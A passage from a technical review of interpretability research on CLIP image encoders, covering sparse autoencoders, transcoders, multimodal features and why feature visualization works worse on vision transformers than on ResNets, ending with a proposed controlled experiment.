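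A quarter of the features (12,288) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the patch vectors' original coordinates (192) reached about 50, so each coordinate reached more words on average than each feature. Joseph and colleagues attribute the features' overall advantage to their number, since the steerable share is similar for both. The features are also not very sparse on patches, with 300 to 700 active at once to describe a vector of 768 numbers.

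*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how much the images that activate a feature have in common. It scores each feature by the average DINOv2 similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. In a study, 71 participants' judgments of which of two image sets was more focused on one concept matched the score 79 percent of the time. For the class token of ViT-L/14@336px, the best original coordinate scored 0.01 in every layer tested. With one type of autoencoder, the best feature scored 0.57 to 0.73 when the dictionary was no larger than the original vector, and 1.00 when it was 64 times as large.

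Some of this gap probably comes from the score. The method rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. An original coordinate takes both positive and negative values, so an ordinary photograph falls somewhere in the middle and still gets considerable weight. The score then mostly measures how similar random photographs are, even if the coordinate's top images all show violins. A sparse feature avoids this because it is exactly zero for most images. The figures also cover only the best feature in each dictionary, and a feature that responds to just two nearly identical photographs could score close to 1. The autoencoders clearly find some very specific features, but we can't tell from the published figures how common they are.

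Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the features are interpretable either. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained autoencoders on the patch representations of three encoders, including the CLIP-like SigLIP. The reconstructions explained 89 to 99 percent of the variance. To test the features, the researchers divided photographs into 16 squares and had a model caption each square. A language model then guessed a feature's concept from the captions and activations of five images, and used this guess to predict the feature's activations on ten others. For SigLIP, the average correlation between predicted and true activations was only 0.06 to 0.35, depending on the dataset and the type of autoencoder.

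This test may underrate abstract features, because the captions describe only textures, shapes and colours. A feature for Harry Potter would be unlikely to do well. Chiaburu and colleagues also found very low monosemanticity scores, and in all nine combinations of encoder and dataset the scores fell as the autoencoder became sparser. The formula printed in the 2025 paper would produce this pattern automatically, because it divides by the number of all image pairs instead of by their total weight. Under that formula, a feature active on 1 percent of images could score at most 0.0001.

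### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input and can therefore take the layer's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from one layer also contribute to the outputs of later ones. If $z_i$ holds the features of layer $i$, the prediction for layer $j$ is

$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j} z_i W_{i\to j}$$

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. Each layer had 16 times as many features as a patch vector has dimensions, and in two of the three versions only 128 features could be active at once. Averaged over layers, the transcoders' predictions explained 85 to 95 percent of the variance. ViT-B/32's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 80.4 percent, and it stayed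 there when transcoders replaced the last five feed-forward layers. With all twelve replaced, errors built up and accuracy fell to 68.9 percent, slightly below the 70.1 percent reached with ordinary transcoders.

Cross-layer transcoders show how the layers combine. For patches, most of each layer's output came from that layer's own features, while the class token drew on features from many depths. But Chatzoudis and colleagues analyse whole layers and leave discovering individual concepts to future work. Their figures therefore measure how faithful the replacement is, not whether a person could interpret its parts.

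### Pictures and written words

None of this yet shows a counterpart to Goh's multimodal neurons. The closest example from the 2024 experiment is a feature for Italy, whose top images included a photograph of Italian writing and one of a dog with a watermark from a ".it" website. The feature resembles a region neuron in RN50x4, but a few photographs aren't enough to rule out that it was responding to something else in them.

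Other features seem specific to writing. Joseph and colleagues printed misleading words on photographs and found 495 features, about 1 percent of the dictionary, that responded to the added text or pointed in a similar direction. Switching them off raised accuracy on one set of mislabelled photographs from 54 to 79 percent and lowered it on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 percentage points.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared drawings with written words more directly. They collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and separated icons that picture a concept, such as flames and a scowling face for "angry", from images that mainly spell it out. They then trained transcoders with 49,152 features per layer on an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and traced which features supported the match between an image and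 its concept's name. For pictures, many paths ran through features for colours and shapes or for recognizable objects. For written words, a distinct group of paths led from simple visual features to features for text. Adding noise to the most important paths sharply reduced the probability of the correct name, while the same noise on random paths had almost no effect.

The two routes could meet in a feature that responds to both the drawing and the word, or only in the final embedding, where anything that matches the caption "angry" has to end up. The study doesn't show which. Its labels also hide some polysemanticity, because the researchers linked each feature to words by correlation but kept, for each image, only the words for things in it. A feature for both "red" and "circle" is therefore labeled only "red" when the image contains red but no circle. Comparing the late features that are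 active for a microphone icon and for the written word "news" would test more directly whether the routes share a feature.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a ViT-L/14 whose training encourages sparse features from the start. One feature responds to British currency, buildings and food, and another only to David Beckham. The researchers named the features by running 98,619 words through the text encoder. The model therefore links the names to the pictures, but this doesn't show that the features respond to writing inside an image. The results also aren't evidence about OpenAI's encoders, whose training didn't encourage sparse features.

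On balance, ViT encoders contain recognizable concepts, including broad ones like those in RN50x4, so illegible optimized images don't mean the concepts are missing. The concepts seem easier to find as directions than as single neurons. It is unknown whether single neurons represent a concept less often in a ViT than in a ResNet, because nobody has judged random samples of neurons from both by the same standard.

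### Sparse features as targets for optimization

If superposition makes the images of single neurons unclear, optimizing an image for a sparse feature should give a clearer result. The procedure is nearly the same, because a feature before its ReLU is a direction in the layer's activations. As with a ResNet neuron, optimizing the value before the ReLU is safer. *SALVE* (2025) uses the usual augmentations and penalties for such features.

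The 2024 experiment targeted four features of the CLIP autoencoder, for tennis, Border Terriers, mushrooms, and birds on branches. The tennis image contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP" (Association of Tennis Professionals). Like "Imbewu" in the South Africa neuron's image, the letters fit the subject although nobody asked for them, but a match of only three letters is more likely to be a coincidence. The results depended heavily on the settings, and the method required too much computation to use on the whole dictionary.

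Neither the 2024 experiment nor Colin and colleagues' study, which used MACO images of CLIP features, compared images of features with images of neurons from the same layer. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on DINOv3, and the features did far better. The same may well hold for CLIP. A test would need perhaps 50 random features and 50 random feed-forward neurons from one layer, the same optimization recipe for both, and judges who don't know which images are which. However, the autoencoder learned from photographs, so a feature with a clear meaning on photographs could still respond to meaningless patterns in an optimized image.

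### Dependence on photographs and word lists

Sparse features depend on the image collection even more than dataset examples do, because the autoencoder is also trained on it. Most of the autoencoders above were trained on ImageNet, in which 118 of the 1,000 classes are dogs and drawings and logos are rare. A feature for Spider-Man as a comic-book figure would rarely be active during training, so the autoencoder is unlikely to learn it. The collection also affects which images can illustrate a feature. The top images for Italy included many ambulances and those for Harry Potter many bridges, because ImageNet has classes for both objects. Descriptions in words have a similar limit, because a list of common English words is unlikely to include "Imbewu".

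When a photograph activates a feature, it is hard to tell which part of the photograph matters, just as it is with a neuron. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph gives the example of an ImageNet picture labelled "burrito" that also shows a man, his shirt and the cutlery on the table. Autoencoders trained on patches help because they give every feature a separate activation at each position. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) uses these activations to locate a feature within a photograph. The method in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lets users select a few patches and retrieve other images with similar content.

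The resulting maps are only a rough guide. Attention has already mixed information between patches, so a feature that is active on the burrito may depend on the man's open mouth. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested directions learned from labelled images in several transformers, including CLIP ViT-L/14. Many patches on the labelled object activated the direction no more than the background did, and only the strongest 5 to 10 percent of activations on the object reliably indicated it. To check which part of a photograph matters, one can cover the burrito, then the man, and see which change lowers the activation.

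## What explains the difference between ResNet and ViT encoders

CLIP's ViT encoders contain recognizable concepts, so a lack of them doesn't explain why the encoders' optimized images are usually illegible. The cause could be the transformer design or the training on captions. Networks trained on ImageNet's category labels help separate these two explanations, because ResNets and ViTs have each been trained both ways. The table shows results from standard activation maximization, with ordinary augmentations and without heavy noise.

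| | ImageNet labels | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet or a close relative | Legible on GoogLeNet, weaker on ResNet-50, noisy on ResNet50V2 | Often legible on RN50 and RN50x4, difficult on the largest models |
| ViT | Incoherent for feed-forward neurons, mixed for output neurons | Incoherent for feed-forward neurons |

Feature visualization is also difficult on ViTs trained on labels, so training on captions can't be the only cause. RN50x4 was trained on captions too, and it still yields legible images. OpenAI found that many techniques developed for convolutional networks worked on CLIP directly. Captions may even help. Kazemi and colleagues judged their CLIP inversions much better than earlier inversions of classifiers, and suspect that CLIP's larger training set is the reason.

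This leaves the design as the more likely cause, but the table is not a controlled experiment. Its results come from different teams, who used different targets and settings and mostly judged the images by eye. Results also vary within the upper row. Fel and colleagues list ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet-50 trained on labels, beside the ViT as a network on which the Fourier method fails.

Among OpenAI's own models, RN50x4 and ViT-B/16 are a closer match. Their image encoders each have about 87 million parameters and were trained on the same image-text pairs. Their zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet are about 66 and 69 percent. None of the studies discussed here visualized neurons in both encoders with the same method. Zimmermann and colleagues saw the standard method fail on a CLIP ViT, but that model was probably from OpenCLIP, not OpenAI.

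### Patches and attention across the whole image

A ViT's first step treats each patch separately. If $E$ is the linear map from a patch's pixels to its vector, and $\delta_p$ is the gradient at the vector of patch $p$, the gradient at the pixels is

$$\nabla_{x_p}a=E^{\top}\delta_p$$

Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so nothing in this step makes the gradient continuous across a patch border. In a ResNet, neighbouring filter windows overlap, which links the gradients of adjacent pixels. In ViT-B/32, $E$ also reduces each patch's 3,072 colour values to 768 numbers, so the gradient can change a patch in at most 768 independent directions. Without shifts or penalties, gradient ascent on pixels would leave about three quarters of the initial noise's energy unchanged. Random shifts help by moving the patch borders at every step.

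If this account is right, ViT images should show a visible grid, and larger patches should give worse images. There is some evidence for the grid. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) optimized images to match the embeddings of photographs. Images from an adversarially fine-tuned DINO ViT-B/16 often showed square patches, and they suggest the ViT's patches are the likely cause. The images still showed the features of the original photographs, so a grid doesn't necessarily make an image illegible. But the VITAL tests go against the prediction about patch size, because Fourier images from ViT-L/32, which has larger patches, were more recognizable than those from ViT-L/16.

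Attention could make ViTs harder to visualize because any patch can influence any other from the first block on, which gives gradient ascent many indirect ways to raise an activation. Ghiasi and colleagues found that in every block before the last, neurons stay active mainly where their features appear. Trained ViTs therefore make limited use of these indirect routes on photographs, but an optimized image could still exploit them. Ghiasi and colleagues also applied their noise recipe to 38 models, including Swin, a transformer whose attention covers only a small window at a time. Running the standard recipe on Swin would test whether global attention is the problem.

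ConvNeXt is a convolutional network without attention, but it borrows several features from transformers. It begins by cutting the image into small separate patches, and its blocks widen and compress each position's vector with a GELU in between. Görgün and colleagues report that most visualization methods work poorly on ConvNeXt as well as on ViTs, so attention isn't necessary for them to fail. However, when Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the settings for each neuron, they got images from ConvNeXt-B that they could test on people, but no coherent images from the ViTs. ConvNeXt may therefore be an intermediate case, which would mean that attention adds to a difficulty that other features of modern networks also cause.

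### Crowded and unaligned coordinates

The two explanations for the failures on keys, queries and values were crowding and coordinates that need not line up with features. Under either explanation, feed-forward neurons should give clearer images. Ghiasi and colleagues found that they did with the same recipe, so differences in settings can't explain why feed-forward neurons gave clearer images than keys, queries and values.

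However, this contrast is between parts of a ViT, and it doesn't easily explain how ViTs differ from ResNets. A feed-forward layer in ViT-B/16 has 3,072 neurons, more than the 2,560 in RN50x4's last convolutional layer, and its GELU acts on each neuron separately. By this account, visualizations of its neurons should be about as clear as the ResNet's, but the standard method fails there too.

One could reply that the feed-forward neurons get their input from the crowded 768-number vectors that connect the blocks. In a ResNet, a ReLU acts on each channel of the corresponding pathway at the end of every block, which encourages features to line up with channels. A ViT has no such function on its main pathway, so patterns unrelated to a neuron's subject might raise its activation slightly, and gradient ascent could add many of them together. This is plausible, but none of the studies discussed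 here measured this effect.

Crowding also isn't peculiar to transformers. Zhou and colleagues found that sparse features gave much clearer images than single neurons in a convolutional version of DINOv3. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants scored about 80 percent with photographs for every model, including both ViTs, which would be surprising if most ViT neurons had no recognizable subject. People can reach part of such a score by elimination, however, and an automated measure later ranked the CLIP ViT somewhat below the CLIP ResNet-50. ViT neurons may therefore be a little harder to interpret, but hardly enough to explain why visualizations show pictures for ResNets and speckle for ViTs.

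### Patch vectors with abnormally large values

Some ViTs, including CLIP encoders, produce a few patch vectors with much larger values than the rest. These vectors tend to appear in plain background areas, starting in the middle blocks, and seem to hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch. An optimized image might raise a neuron's summed activation by producing such vectors instead of depicting anything.

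The size of these vectors wouldn't raise the activation directly, because CLIP's ViTs rescale every patch vector before the feed-forward layer. But after the rescaling, a few huge coordinates would dominate the vector and could activate any neuron that responds to them. If this caused the failures, a failed image's activation would be concentrated in a few patches, unrelated neurons would produce similar images, and early blocks would be largely unaffected.

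The studies discussed here don't report any of these measurements. Ghiasi and colleagues' failed images for the attention layers are mixed evidence. The problem was more extreme in deeper blocks, which fits this explanation and crowding equally well. But their examples for keys, queries and values were already illegible in early blocks, which neither explanation easily accounts for. Plotting the length of each patch vector for a failed image would be a simple first check. A better test would compare ViTs trained with and without registers, which are extra tokens that give the network another place to store global information and largely prevent the abnormal vectors.

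### Model size

If size is the problem, optimized images should get worse as networks grow, whatever their design. Goh and colleagues had trouble with the largest CLIP models, which fits this, particularly if those models were ResNets, which seems likely. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, scores with optimized images also seemed to decline as the models' ImageNet accuracy rose. GoogLeNet, which was among the best, has 6.8 million parameters, compared with 89 million for ConvNeXt-B. But the models also differ in design and training.

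The number of parameters probably doesn't explain the difference. RN50x4 and ViT-B/16 are about the same size, and VGG, an older convolutional network, has more parameters than either. Fel and colleagues attribute the excess fine detail in their ViT's optimized images, which VGG's images lacked, to depth. They say that deeper networks need more and stronger augmentations, and that beyond some depth the Fourier method no longer keeps fine detail out. VGG fits this explanation, since it has fewer than 20 layers with weights. But ResNet50V2 has about as many layers as an ordinary ResNet-50, so depth can't explain why Fel and colleagues single it out, unless the ordinary version does nearly as badly.

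The excess detail doesn't seem to reflect what ViTs rely on in photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues removed high frequencies from ImageNet images and found that accuracy fell much less for ViTs than for ResNets. A network that doesn't need fine detail can still react to fine patterns that are far stronger than in any photograph, so the excess detail is probably a product of the search.

### A recipe tuned on GoogLeNet

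Researchers refined the standard feature visualization method for years, mostly on GoogLeNet. If this tuning is the main cause of the difference, other convolutional networks should also do badly with the default settings, and suitable settings should produce good visualizations for ViTs. The first prediction holds up well. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best settings varied with the network and even within a layer. In their test with optimized images, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did significantly better than every other model except GoogLeNet.

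Fel and colleagues' data allow a more direct check. The table shows the share of optimized images that the six judging networks assigned to the intended class, averaged over 500 output neurons in each of the three classifiers.

| Network visualized | Fourier recipe | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 38% | 91% |
| FlexiViT | 40% | 81% |
| ViT | 40% | 64% |

With the Fourier recipe, the ResNet did no better than the two ViTs. With MACO, all three improved, but the ResNet improved by 54 points and the ViT by only 24. The Fourier recipe seems to have hidden a real difference because it worked poorly on all three encoders. Part of the remaining gap may come from the judges, since all six were convolutional networks, which may respond more readily to patterns that suit another convolutional network.

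Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, would activate an output neuron more. Participants found the ViT significantly harder to predict than ResNet-50 or VGG16. This result pools all conditions, including one in which participants saw no optimized image, so it may partly reflect how covering an object affects each network. MACO's images helped participants significantly more than seeing no optimized image, but the Fourier images didn't.

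The second prediction has only partial support. Ghiasi and colleagues' noise produces legible images from ViTs, and Zhu and Cangelosi got recognizable output neurons from a ViT with Fourier coefficients and ordinary augmentations. But Fel and colleagues write that the Fourier method fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations are used. They didn't publish a systematic search over settings, so tuning may still account for much of the gap.

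### Different results from the same design

The trained weights seem to matter as well as the architecture, because encoders with the same design can give very different images. In Fort and Whitaker's work, some CLIP models failed for unexplained reasons, and Kazemi and colleagues got poor inversions from RN50 when it was trained on 15 million pairs or fewer.

Croce and colleagues changed only the weights of OpenCLIP's ConvNeXt-B encoder. They inverted embeddings by gradient ascent from a noisy grey image, without augmentations. With the original weights, this produced noise. After adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, the same procedure recovered subjects, colours, layout and even small text from embeddings of 640 numbers. Using captions as targets also produced recognizable images, though less realistic ones.

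The noise from the unaltered ConvNeXt is weak evidence about convolutional CLIP encoders in particular, because optimization without augmentations also fails on GoogLeNet. When Croce and colleagues optimized several augmented copies together, the unaltered encoder also produced some meaningful images. The effect of fine-tuning is more informative because it suggests that sensitivity to small, precise patterns is a large part of the problem, and that an encoder can lose much of this sensitivity without a change in design.

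ViTs might be more sensitive in this way. Croce and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-B with ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, all trained on LAION-2B and similar in size. The encoders had to decide which of two images looked more like a third. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255, accuracy fell to 0.0 percent for all three. After one type of fine-tuning, it was 74.3 percent for ConvNeXt-B, 71.8 for ViT-B/32 and 71.5 for ViT-B/16, so the fine-tuning helped both designs by similar amounts. We can't tell from the zeros which encoder is more sensitive before fine-tuning, because a much weaker attack might have reduced their accuracy by different amounts.

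On this evidence, ResNets and ViTs probably differ in degree rather than in kind. ViTs seem to need stronger protection against fine patterns than older ResNets do, but so do some newer or larger convolutional networks. Part of the transformer design very likely contributes, since the gap remained under MACO, but no published result shows which part.

### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would train ResNet and ViT encoders on the same image-caption pairs, at the same resolution and with the same loss. Matching size and accuracy at once is difficult, so the comparison would need several sizes of each design, from which to choose a ResNet and a ViT that are close on both. Training three copies of each from different random starting weights would show how much encoders of the same design vary. The training set would have to be large, since RN50 gave poor inversions after 15 million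 pairs and the comparison would be uninformative if both designs failed. Training both designs on labels as well would complete the two-by-two table (ResNet or ViT, captions or labels).

A small pilot could use either OpenAI's RN50x4, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 or the three OpenCLIP encoders that Croce and colleagues used. Neither set includes repeated training runs, so the pilot couldn't separate the effect of the design from chance differences between encoders.

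The neurons should be drawn at random from several depths, using channels before the ReLU in the ResNets and feed-forward neurons before the GELU in the ViTs, except in the ViTs' last block. Each encoder would get the same tuning budget, for example 200 combinations of parametrization, shifts, noise, penalties and step size, tried on 20 neurons left out of the final test. At 90 seconds per image, this would take 100 hours per encoder on one graphics card. The settings could be chosen by an automatic measure of how similar the optimized images are to the neuron's top photographs, provided that the images activate the neuron at least as strongly as the photographs. Running the unmodified GoogLeNet recipe as well would show how much the tuning changed.

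People who don't know which encoder they are looking at would then judge the images in the two-choice task. Let $s$ be their score with optimized images, $p$ their score with photographs and $b$ their score with uninformative references. The ratio

$$\frac{s-b}{p-b}$$

is the share of the benefit of photographs that the optimized images provide. With scores of 70, 80 and 60 percent, it is one half. It separates a bad picture of an understandable neuron from a neuron that nobody can understand from photographs either, though it becomes unreliable when $p$ is close to $b$.

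Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that about 84 neurons with 30 answers each are enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. Each condition takes 63 participants, whom they paid $2.79 each, for a total of about $176. Testing twelve encoders (two designs, two kinds of training, three copies of each) with three kinds of reference images would cost about $6,300, before fees and rejected answers. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take roughly four times as many neurons. Training the encoders would cost far more than having people judge the images.

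| Result after equal tuning | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| ResNets and ViTs score the same | The old recipe suited GoogLeNet |
| ViTs score lower with optimized images only | Patches or attention hinder the optimization |
| ViTs score lower with photographs too | Their neurons are more crowded |
| Larger encoders of both designs score lower | Size or depth |
| Registers close the gap | Abnormally large patch vectors |

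Visualizing features from two more encoders would help distinguish the effects of patches from those of attention. One is a ViT that starts with a few overlapping convolutions instead of separate patches. The other is a Swin encoder, which keeps the patches but restricts attention to small windows.
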